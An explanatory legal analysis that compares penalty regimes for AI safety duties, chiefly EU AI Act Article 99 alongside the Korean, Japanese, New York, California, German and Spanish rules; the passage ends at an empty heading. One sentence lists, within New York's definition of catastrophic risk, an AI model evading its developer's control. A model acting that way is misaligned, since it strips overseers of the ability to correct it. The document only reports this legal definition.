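# Which AI safety obligations carry financial penalties

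## How a legal duty comes to carry a penalty

AI safety obligations are duties meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Legislatures impose most of them on the companies that build AI systems or offer them to the public, and some companies add promises of their own. The usual duties are to test a system for dangerous abilities, report accidents to a public authority and assess risks. A company that neglects such a duty may owe millions of dollars or nothing, and the wording of the duty alone often doesn't show which.

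Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes a duty without a penalty. Under Article 7, any business that develops or uses AI "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government", but none of the 28 articles in the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), sets a penalty. By contrast, under Article 31(1) of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, a company must tell its users in advance that a product runs on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. If it does not, the Ministry of Science and ICT can fine it up to 30 million won, about $20,000.

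### What developers have to do

Safety testing examines what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. Testers may check, for example, whether it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack with no person steering it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, includes both dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison with California's law by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the rest of the definition as a model that evades its developer's control, or one that contributes to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or to at least $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

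Incident reporting means telling an authority, by a deadline, that something has gone wrong. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it reasonably believes a critical safety incident has occurred, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days.

In a risk assessment, a developer works out which harms its system could cause, judges how likely and serious they are, and decides what to do about them. Article 32 of the Korean Act, quoted in English in Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), requires this "throughout the entire AI lifecycle" for the largest systems. Test results feed into the assessment, and an accident after release should lead the developer to revise it.

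An authority can prove some of these breaches much more easily than others. It can show that a report was late by comparing two dates, but to show that a risk assessment was poor, it needs experts to say what a good one would have found, and the developer will have its own experts. Duties to report and publish are therefore probably more likely to carry fines than duties about the quality of the underlying work.

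Many of the duties bind only the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and South Korea all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. South Korea's duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. No Korean model had reached the compute threshold when Park wrote in 2026. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training took 3.8 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4.

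A revenue threshold is meant to spare small firms. In California and New York, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as a large frontier developer and takes on extra duties. The main one is to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. In New York, a start-up that crosses the compute threshold but has little revenue does not have to publish a framework, though it must still report incidents and publish a report before release.

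### Four questions to ask of a duty

A developer can owe money for breaking a duty only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does a penalty clause reach the duty? A penalty clause is the provision that fixes which breaches cost money, how much at most, and who may collect it.
2. Does the clause cover this kind of developer?
3. Does an authority have the power to act?
4. Has the date of application come?

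The Korean Act's penalty chapter has two provisions, Articles 42 and 43, according to the list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026). Park groups Article 42 with the rules on public institutions, which leaves Article 43 for businesses. According to the law firm BKL, Article 43 covers three breaches: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative (a duty of large foreign providers with no office in Korea), and failing to comply with a corrective order, in which the ministry tells a company to fix a breach.

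It is less clear who falls under these rules. The Act places the duties on "AI business operators", a category covering both those who develop AI and those who build services on top of it. It leaves the ministry to divide the duties between the two groups, and Park finds that the ministry did so vaguely. In November 2026, *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) still reported complaints that nobody can say for certain who bears which duty. The Act clearly does not cover ordinary users, which leaves a gap because, by Park's account, they make most deepfakes, the convincing fake images and recordings that the labelling rules target.

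Article 40 allows the ministry to investigate suspected breaches, inspect a company's premises and demand its records, as FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has allowed fines since January 2026, but the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, which will last until late January 2027 at the earliest. According to the US Commercial Service's market guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry will still intervene during this period in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. As of December 2026, a company that forgets to notify its users can therefore be fined under the law, but most likely won't be.

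### Four kinds of duty

Whether a penalty clause reaches a duty is not always a plain yes or no. The possible answers sort duties into four kinds:

- A **directly fineable duty** is one that a penalty clause names or plainly covers, so that breaching it is enough for a fine.
- An **indirectly fineable duty** is one that no penalty clause names, but whose breach an authority can punish as the breach of another duty that is named. Suppose a law sets no fine for skipping a safety test but does set one for publishing a false safety report. A developer that skips the test and reports that it took place can then be made to pay. California's penalty clause works partly in this roundabout way, through the developer's own published framework.
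- An **order-backed duty** costs money only if the developer breaches it, receives an official order to comply, and disobeys the order.
- A **declaratory duty** stands in a law or a public promise with no financial penalty attached.

One law can contain several kinds of duty. The table sorts the main duties in the Korean Act, based on the sanctions listed for each duty in the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) and, for Article 32, on FPF's account of the ministry's powers.

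| Duty in the Korean Act | Article | What follows a breach | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI | 31(1) | Fine of up to 30 million won | Directly fineable |
| Appoint a domestic representative | 36 | Fine of up to 30 million won | Directly fineable |
| Label AI-generated content | 31(2) and (3) | Corrective order, then a fine for disobeying it | Order-backed |
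| Assess and reduce the risks of the largest systems, monitor accidents, and submit the results | 32 | Corrective order, then a fine for disobeying it | Order-backed |
| Keep a risk management plan, human oversight and records for high-impact AI | 34 | Corrective order, then a fine for disobeying it | Order-backed |
| Assess the effect of high-impact AI on fundamental rights | 35 | No fine | Declaratory |

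High-impact AI is the Korean term for systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as hiring, lending, medical devices and nuclear power.

On the lawyers' reading, a company that fails to label AI content in South Korea can be fined only if the ministry orders it to add the label and it still does not. An order-backed duty like this is easy to misread as a directly fineable one. Semafor, for instance, reported that someone who fails to label AI content could face a fine of up to 30 million won.

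Oddly, the sorting also means that a firm that forgets a notice on its chatbot can be fined immediately, while a firm that trains one of the world's largest models without any risk assessment first gets an order and a chance to comply. One argument for this is that nobody can dispute whether a notice was on the screen, whereas the ministry may need to specify what an adequate risk assessment contains before it can fairly punish a company for lacking one. But a developer can then wait for the order before doing the work, and for a model already in use the order may come too late.

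Japan's Act is entirely declaratory for businesses. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests and offers "guidance, advice" and information, but the Act sets no sanction for a company that ignores them. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* states that the Act prescribes no penalties, and OECD's *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026) describes a law that encourages voluntary action. This may change, since the government must review the Act and take any measures it finds necessary.

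A declaratory duty can still create a financial incentive. Under Article 35 of the Korean Act, a company "shall endeavor" to assess the effect of high-impact AI on fundamental rights. A company that doesn't faces no fine, but state agencies must give priority consideration to assessed products. For a firm that sells to the government, that preference could easily be worth more than 30 million won.

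### Fines, civil penalties and orders

The Korean fine is an administrative fine, which a public authority, or in some countries a court, imposes for breaking a regulation. The European Union also usually uses administrative fines, and the maximum fines in its AI Act run to millions of euros. American states more often use civil penalties. These are paid to the state, and the state's attorney general usually has to win them in a lawsuit. New York's RAISE Act uses both routes. The attorney general sues over breaches, but the Department of Financial Services can itself charge a large frontier developer up to $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement about matters such as its ownership. Neither route compensates people who were hurt. They would need a right to sue under the statute, which New York's lawmakers expressly declined to create.

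A periodic penalty payment is a sum that an authority charges for each day a company continues to disobey an order. Unlike a fine, which punishes past conduct, it makes continued disobedience more expensive. New York's daily charge has much the same effect, although it applies to a missing filing rather than a disobeyed order. A developer that failed to file for a full year would owe at most $365,000.

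Authorities can also issue non-monetary orders, which may cost a company more than a fine. The Korean ministry can order a company to stop an unlawful practice immediately. The maximum fine of 30 million won equals about sixteen minutes of revenue for a company that takes in 1 trillion won a year, one of the sizes at which a foreign provider must appoint a domestic representative. An order that took such a company's main product off the market for an afternoon would cost it far more. Yet the fine for defying the order is also capped at 30 million won, so a company that obeys presumably does so for other reasons, such as its reputation or its wish to keep doing business in Korea.

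All these figures are maximums, so they limit what an authority or court may impose but don't set the penalty for a particular breach. New York's civil penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they scale with the severity of the offence, so a report filed a few hours late should draw a much smaller penalty than a concealed disaster. A developer's total penalty can also exceed the stated maximum. California's $1 million ceiling, for example, applies to each violation, and a developer may commit several.

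A company's expected penalty also depends on how likely an authority is to act. Suppose a developer faces a maximum penalty of $1 million, thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the attorney general will sue and win, and guesses that the court would then impose half the maximum. Its expected penalty is $25,000, which is less than the cost of many safety tests. During Korea's grace period, the chance of a fine for an ordinary breach is close to zero, so the expected penalty is too.

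## What the EU AI Act fines in high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a short list of AI practices and sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, whose errors can endanger people or violate their rights. High-risk systems include those used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and border control, and those covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, usually as safety components of products such as medical devices or lifts. Whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name is its provider, and whoever uses it in their work is a deployer. For example, a software company that sells its own program for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the program is a deployer.

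The Act's maximum fines are far above South Korea's 30 million won. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the Act's duties and penalties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text of the Act with the changes marked.

### The three tiers of fines

Article 99 sets three maximum fines. Each is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher for a large company or lower for a small one. The last three columns of the table show the maximum fines for three hypothetical companies.

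| Breach | Maximum fine | Large company, turnover €10 billion | Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | Small firm, turnover €20 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practice, Article 99(3) | €35 million or 7% | €700 million | €35 million | €1.4 million |
| Breach of a listed duty, Article 99(4) | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | €3 million | €600,000 |
| Wrong or incomplete answer to an authority, Article 99(5) | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million | €1 million | €200,000 |

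A small mid-cap is a firm that has outgrown the EU's category of small and medium-sized enterprises but is not yet large. The Omnibus added Article 99(6a), which caps these firms' fines at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, but only in the second and third tiers. For a banned practice, their cap is still the higher of the two. A small firm with €40 million in turnover risks at most €2.8 million for a banned practice, while a mid-cap with €100 million risks up to €35 million, more than a third of its annual turnover.

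The third tier of fines applies only to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that a company supplies "in reply to a request", so a company that has received no request cannot breach it by staying silent.

National authorities, or courts in some countries, decide how much a company pays. Under Article 99(7), they consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional, and what the company gained from it. They also consider how they learned of the breach, in particular whether the company reported it.

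These fines do not apply to some high-risk systems. Article 2(2) exempts AI in cars, aircraft, trains and ships from nearly all of the Act, including the fines in Article 99. According to the recitals (the explanatory introduction) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), machinery is now in the same group, so any fine for unsafe AI in a factory robot has to come from the law on machinery.

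### The duties on the list

Breaches of most safety duties can draw only second-tier fines. Article 99(4) applies these fines to breaches of the articles it lists, and for providers it lists Article 16.

Article 16 lists twelve duties for providers. Point (a) requires them to ensure that their systems meet the technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which include risk management (Article 9), technical documentation (Article 11), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Point (c) requires a quality management system, meaning the written policies and procedures a company uses to control its work. Article 17 specifies what it must contain, including procedures for testing before, during and after development.

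An authority can fine a provider that sells a high-risk system without managing its risks or testing it properly. It cannot fine the provider before the system is put on the market or into service, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until then. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

Deployers can be fined for breaching Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and monitor how the system works. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authority.

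Article 26(5) also covers serious incidents. A serious incident is a failure that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty is in Article 26, which Article 99(4) lists, so a deployer can be fined directly for breaching it.

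The list also covers the duties of importers, distributors, and the bodies that certify high-risk systems, as well as the transparency duties in Article 50. The Omnibus added point (da), which covers duties along the supply chain. For example, if a hiring tool contains another company's AI model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. Failing to do so can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

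### The duties left off the list

Four safety duties appear neither in Article 99(4) nor in Article 16.

The most important obligation is the provider's duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if somebody died. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly an unlawful practice that harms people in several member states.

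Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means the provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout the system's lifetime. The provider could then notice, for instance, that a diagnostic program has become less accurate since a hospital changed its scanners.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, and what the deployer will do if it happens. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool doesn't have to complete one.

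The Omnibus weakened Article 4, which covers staff training in AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff "to their best extent". They now have to "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Parliament and Council said the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones most.

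Several pieces of evidence suggest that Article 99(4) is a closed list. It applies to "any of the following provisions", with no phrase such as "in particular" to leave room for others. Recital 168 of the original Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, refers to upper limits for "certain specific infringements". When lawmakers amended the list in July 2026, they added the supply-chain entry but none of these four duties. Article 75c, which lets the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems) fine companies for any breach in the systems it supervises, also refers expressly to provisions "not listed in Article 99(4)".

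It is less clear why the four are missing. Incident reporting and monitoring may be missing only because of how the Act was drafted. Article 16 collects duties from Chapter III, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. That doesn't explain why Article 27 is missing, since it is in Chapter III and directly follows a listed article.

The table shows whether Article 99 sets a maximum fine for each of the main safety duties. In the last two rows, "declaratory" means that it does not, though a member state may still set its own penalty under Article 99(1).

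| Duty | Article | How Article 99 reaches it | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider: keep safeguards against non-consensual intimate images | 5(1)(ba), 5(1a) | First tier, 7% | Directly fineable |
| Provider: manage risks | 9 | Second tier, through 16(a) | Directly fineable |
| Provider: have procedures for testing | 17(1)(d) | Second tier, through 16(c) | Directly fineable |
| Provider: draw up and keep technical documentation | 11, 18 | Second tier, through 16(a) and (d) | Directly fineable |
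| Provider: design the system for human oversight | 14 | Second tier, through 16(a) | Directly fineable |
| Provider: tell the authority that a system presents a risk | 20(2) | Second tier, through 16(j) | Directly fineable |
| Deployer: monitor the system and report serious incidents | 26(5) | Second tier | Directly fineable |
| Provider: monitor the system after sale | 72 | Not listed, but 17(1)(h) requires a monitoring system | Indirectly fineable |
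| Provider: report serious incidents | 73 | Not listed, but 17(1)(i) requires a procedure and 20(2) often requires a warning | Indirectly fineable in many cases |
| Certain deployers: assess the impact on fundamental rights | 27 | Not listed | Declaratory, with one exception |
| Both: support AI literacy | 4 | Not listed | Declaratory |

The exception for Article 27 concerns live facial recognition by the police in public places. Article 5 bans it except for a few purposes, and Article 5(2) allows those uses only if the police force has completed an Article 27 assessment. A force that skips the assessment is therefore arguably engaging in a banned practice, which falls in the first tier of fines. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, so the force might not have to pay anything.

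Article 99 sets no fine for breaching the AI literacy duty in Article 4, but it does cover a narrower training requirement. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with suitable training, so an authority can fine a hospital whose untrained staff supervise a diagnostic system. It cannot fine the hospital under Article 99 for failing to teach the rest of its staff about AI. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* includes AI literacy among the rules whose enforcement "formally begins" on that date, but any penalty for breaching Article 4 alone would have to come from national law.

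### Can one missed report lead to a fine?

Latham & Watkins warns in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) that breaches of the reporting obligations carry "significant liability risks", and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover. These figures come from Article 99(4), which doesn't list Article 73, the article on incident reporting, and didn't when the firm wrote. The firm cites articles for the provider's duty to investigate an incident and the authority's follow-up measures, but none for the fine.

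The warning is accurate for deployers, who report under Article 26. For providers, it is accurate only if an authority can punish the missed report as a breach of another duty, most obviously Article 17. That article requires the quality management system to include "procedures related to the reporting of a serious incident in accordance with Article 73". A provider without such procedures breaches Article 17, and an authority can fine it through Article 16(c) even if no incident ever happens. This applies to banks too, because Article 17(4) lets their existing governance rules under financial regulation satisfy most of the quality system requirements, but not those on risk management, post-market monitoring or incident-reporting procedures.

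A single missed report is harder to fit under Article 17 when the provider has a reporting procedure. But the article's opening words require a quality system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation", and an authority could argue that the system didn't ensure compliance if a report was missed.

This argument is too broad, because it would make every breach of the Act by a provider of a high-risk system a breach of Article 17 as well, and there would have been little point in listing particular provider duties. Fines also need a clear legal basis, so that a company can tell in advance which conduct can be fined, and a court would probably hesitate to find one in such a general phrase. Article 17's specific wording on incidents requires procedures, and a company can have a sound procedure and still fail to follow it once.

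If a provider repeatedly failed to report serious incidents, rather than missing just one, an authority could reasonably say that it had no quality system "in place". For example, a provider that had ten serious incidents in a year and reported none of them would have a written procedure but not be following it. It is uncertain when separate lapses become a pattern, and no court has ruled on this.

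The indirect route is stronger for post-market monitoring because Article 17(1)(h) requires "the setting-up, implementation and maintenance" of a monitoring system, whereas Article 17(1)(i) requires only procedures for reporting. A provider that writes a monitoring plan but never collects any data has not implemented the system, so it breaches Article 17 as well as Article 72.

Article 20 gives authorities a second, and often better, way to fine a provider that fails to report a serious incident. Under Article 20(2), a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authorities. This duty is directly fineable because Article 16(j) brings it onto the list. Many serious incidents will also show that the system presents such a risk, and the provider must then contact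 the authority under both Article 20 and Article 73. If it doesn't, the authority can fine it under Article 20 without relying on Article 73.

The two duties only partly overlap. Article 73 requires the provider to report an event even if the system contributed to it only indirectly. Article 20(2) requires the provider to warn about a system and describe "the nature of the non-compliance", which suggests that the duty applies only if the system has failed to comply with the Act in some way.

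### A hiring tool that discriminates

Suppose that in January 2028, after the rules for hiring tools have started to apply, a company with a turnover of €1 billion launches a program that ranks job applicants. It builds the program on another firm's language model, so the AI Office's wider power to fine companies over systems built on their own models doesn't apply. The company's written procedure requires staff to pass serious incidents to the legal department, and the legal department to report them within the time limit.

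In May an engineer finds that the program has been marking down applicants with gaps in their employment history, most of them mothers. Employers in Germany, France and Spain have rejected several hundred qualified women as a result. The engineer tells the legal department, which decides to say nothing. The June update removes the fault, and the company doesn't mention it to customers.

This is very likely a serious incident, since discrimination in hiring breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins, an indirect causal link is enough under the draft, which gives the example of qualified applicants disadvantaged in a discriminatory, AI-assisted selection.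 The company therefore had to report within 15 days. It may have had only two days, because the same unlawful practice harmed people in three member states at once.

The company broke Article 73, but Article 99(4) sets no fine for that. Article 17 gives the authority little basis for a fine either, because the procedure existed, the engineer followed it, and the failure was one bad decision by the legal department.

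The authority has a much stronger case under Article 20. The company knew that the program presented a risk to fundamental rights and did not inform the authorities. It also did not tell the employers, which Article 20(1) requires when a provider has to correct a non-compliant system. The maximum fine for these breaches is 3% of turnover, or €30 million. The bias itself may be a further breach, because Article 10 requires providers to look for and correct biases of this kind. When setting the fine, the authority can treat the company's silence as a reason to increase it under Article 99(7).

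The company can be fined for failing to report, but under Article 20 the authority must prove that the system presented a risk, not just that the company missed a deadline.

If the program instead works as designed, but an employer ignores the instructions and sets it to penalize gaps in employment, the provider may well still have to report the incident because the program contributed to unlawful discrimination. The provider can argue, though, that the program complied with the Act and that Article 20 never applied. If that argument succeeds, the provider does not risk a fine under Article 99 for failing to report under Article 73.

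An employer that notices the discrimination and doesn't report it has no such defence, because Article 26(5) requires it to report serious incidents and Article 99(4)(e) allows a fine if it doesn't. The penalty for not reporting is therefore clearer for the company that uses the program than for the company that made it, even though the maker is usually the one that can find the fault.

If the authority requests the provider's incident records and receives an incomplete set, Article 99(5) allows a separate fine of up to 1% of turnover, here €10 million.

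### Safeguards against intimate images

One safety duty, a ban on AI systems that generate certain sexual content, carries a higher maximum fine than any of the duties for high-risk systems. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5(1)(ba) has banned AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) does the same for child sexual abuse material. The main targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude.

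The ban reaches well beyond such apps. Under Article 5(1a), a provider may not market a system that meets either of these descriptions:

- Its intended purpose is to generate the banned material.
- Generating the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

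A general image generator can easily meet the second description, even if its provider never wanted anyone to make such pictures. The system is illegal if users can make them repeatedly with ordinary prompts and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to stop them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, compared with 3% of turnover for a medical device that its maker never tested properly.

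Recital 12 lists examples of safeguards. A provider can remove the relevant images from its training data, train the model to refuse such requests, filter inputs and outputs, or detect users who abuse the system. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. This is hard to demonstrate without red-teaming, in which a provider tries to defeat its own safeguards. The ban therefore comes close to imposing a testing duty backed by the top tier of fines, although it doesn't order any tests. Testing for child sexual abuse material could itself be a crime, but recital 13 mentions red-teaming as a legitimate activity if national law provides a defence for it.

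The provider also has to act after release, because its safeguards must "correct observed or reported misuse". In this one field, a company that ignores complaints risks the Act's largest fine.

Much will depend on how "reasonable" and "adequate" are interpreted. Recital 12 allows for differences in how companies distribute their systems, for example as open-source software that others can copy and run themselves. An authority will probably expect more of a company that runs its image generator on its own website, because that company can watch for misuse and block it. Deployers have a lighter burden, as they break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material.

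### When the fines start to apply

Article 99 has applied since 2 August 2025, but almost none of the duties it enforces for high-risk systems apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III cover which systems count as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 16, 17, 20, 26 and 27. These sections were to apply mostly from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the areas of use in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. In recital 40, the European Parliament and Council blame the postponement on delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

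Many existing systems will stay exempt even then. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Under recital 39, the date of the first unit determines whether a system qualifies. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without any of the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to launch it before the deadline and avoid redesigning it afterwards, possibly including in ways that would make it safer.

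Read literally, the Act has required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents since August 2026. The reporting duty is in Article 73, part of Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable from that day. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also notes that the amendments do not change the dates of duties they do not specifically address.

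Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed. Until December 2027, it is hard to say that any provider legally fits that description. Every high-risk system now on sale also reached the market before the new dates, so under Article 111(2) its operators come under the Act only if its design changes significantly from then on.

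Lawmakers also seem to have expected Articles 72 and 73 to take effect with the other high-risk rules. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, three months before the first of the new start dates. For machinery, recital 42 calls for equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 by 2 August 2028, to match the start of "the relevant high-risk AI system rules".

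Article 73 therefore most likely has no practical effect before 2 December 2027. Even if a court took the literal view, an authority could not use Article 99(4) to fine a provider for failing to report. It would have to base the fine on Article 17 or Article 20, and neither applies yet.

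## Two ways the EU has narrowed the gap

Two provisions of the AI Act can lead to fines for breaching the four safety duties that Article 99(4) leaves out: incident reporting, monitoring after sale, impact assessments and AI literacy. Article 99(1) requires member states to set their own penalties, and Article 75c lets the AI Office fine certain companies for any breach of the Act. The Digital Omnibus reworded Article 99(1) and added Article 75c in July 2026.

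### National penalties under Article 99(1)

Since July 2026 the European Union has required each member state to set penalties and other enforcement measures "applicable to any infringement of this Regulation by operators". Operators include providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The original text used only the word "infringements" and did not list administrative fines among the measures a state could choose. A government would now struggle to argue that it need only penalise the breaches listed in Article 99(4).

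The new wording still leaves much to each government's discretion. National measures "may also include administrative fines, warnings and non-monetary measures", so a country might try to respond to a missed incident report with only a warning. Penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which suggests a warning alone would not be enough, but the Act sets neither a minimum nor a maximum fine for breaches of the unlisted duties.

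An authority also cannot fine a company under Article 99(1) itself. The paragraph applies to governments and sets no amount, so a company owes nothing for an unlisted breach until its country has passed a law penalising it. If a government doesn't pass one, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice. That usually takes years, and a law passed afterwards could not punish earlier breaches.

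### Germany: a fine for missed assessments, none for missed reports

Germany has such a law. The text in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the federal law gazette, came out on 28 July 2026 and took effect the next day. Section 15 sets fines of up to €50,000 for these breaches:

- A deployer carries out no fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, or does it late, wrongly or incompletely. The same fine applies if it fails to update the assessment or to send the authority the results.
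- A provider refuses an authority the documents or access that Article 21 requires.
- A deployer in biometrics, education, employment or essential services such as credit does not give an affected person the explanation of a decision that Article 86 requires.
- A body that certifies AI systems withholds information it owes under Article 45.

Germany has therefore made the impact assessment a directly fineable duty. Section 15 does not include Article 73 on incident reports, Article 72 on monitoring or Article 4 on AI literacy. A provider that hides a serious incident in Germany still risks a fine only if the authority can prove a breach of another article, such as Article 20, which requires providers to warn about risky systems.

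In Germany, the maximum fine for deliberately skipping an assessment is €50,000, and the general law on regulatory offences halves this to €25,000 for negligence. These amounts are low, since a large insurer that uses AI to price health policies might well spend more than €50,000 on a careful assessment. However, an authority may exceed the maximum to take away a company's profit from the breach.

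Many of the organisations that must carry out an assessment can't be fined. Article 27 applies to public bodies as well as some private firms, but section 17(2) of the German act rules out fines against public bodies, both the €50,000 fines and the much larger ones in Article 99. A bank that uses a credit-scoring system without an assessment can be fined, but a state job centre that skips the assessment can't. The exemption also covers a German police force that uses live facial recognition without an assessment.

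Section 15 also means that a provider under investigation may face a smaller fine for refusing to hand over documents than for supplying misleading ones. Misleading documents risk the Act's third-tier fine, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, while section 15 caps the fine for refusing to hand over any documents at €50,000. The authority can avoid this cap where it has asked for proof that a high-risk system meets the technical requirements, because Article 16(k) requires the provider to supply that proof and Article 99(4) covers Article 16.

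Section 15 refers to the original version of the AI Act, "in der Fassung vom 13. Juni 2024". The German president signed the act containing Section 15 on 22 July, five days before the Omnibus entered into force, so the section was evidently based on the old text. This explains why its list does not cover "any infringement". Germany relied on the old Article 99(1) to set some fines for unlisted duties, which suggests that the article already allowed them. The July amendment made this existing option much closer to an obligation for governments.

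Whether Germany now meets that obligation is open to argument, but the stronger reading is that it has to extend its list. Article 99(1) calls for "penalties and other enforcement measures", and German law has no separate penalty for a missed incident report. The government could argue that its authorities' powers to order a provider to correct a breach are enough. Germany has time to extend the list, because the duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems don't apply before December 2027.

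Germany's act also adds breaches of the AI Act to the wrongs that employees can report under the protection of the whistleblower law. This may do more for incident reporting than the German act's fines. An engineer who learns that the legal department has concealed an incident can now report it to the authorities with that protection.

### Spain: the highest class of breach, in a draft

Spain would treat a hidden incident far more severely, but its law is still a draft. Spain's digital ministry announced on 26 May that the cabinet had approved the bill for submission to parliament (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). The lower house's governing board referred it to the economy committee on 8 June (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026).

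The bill sorts breaches into three classes. In its explanatory memorandum, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, the Spanish government puts banned AI practices in the top class, "muy graves" (very serious). It puts a provider's failure to report a serious incident in the same class, arguing that silence hampers the controls meant to prevent or limit harm. Most breaches of the technical and safety requirements for high-risk systems are one class lower, so a provider could commit a more serious offence by not reporting a serious incident than by selling the poorly tested system that caused it.

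The legal magazine Economist & Jurist reports that the most serious breaches could bring fines of up to €35 million, the same fixed sum as in the Act's first tier. The final law could still set a lower maximum for unreported incidents, even though the memorandum puts them in the top class alongside banned practices. The memorandum also says that the bill's ceilings follow the thresholds in Article 99, which reserves €35 million for banned practices.

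Spanish authorities would also be able to use coercive fines to make a company obey a decision, and to order a company to disconnect a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Public bodies would receive warnings and corrective measures, so on this point the Spanish bill resembles the German act.

Germany and Spain differ most sharply on the duty to report accidents, which matters more than any other duty for learning from them. Germany sets no specific fine for failing to report, while the Spanish bill would rank that failure with the worst offences in the Act, even though both countries are applying the same sentence of EU law.

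The penalties in Spain's bill do not bind anyone until Spain passes it. In a country with no implementing law, even the listed breaches are hard to punish, because the Act relies on national law to determine which authority or court imposes the fine and by what procedure.

### The systems that the AI Office supervises

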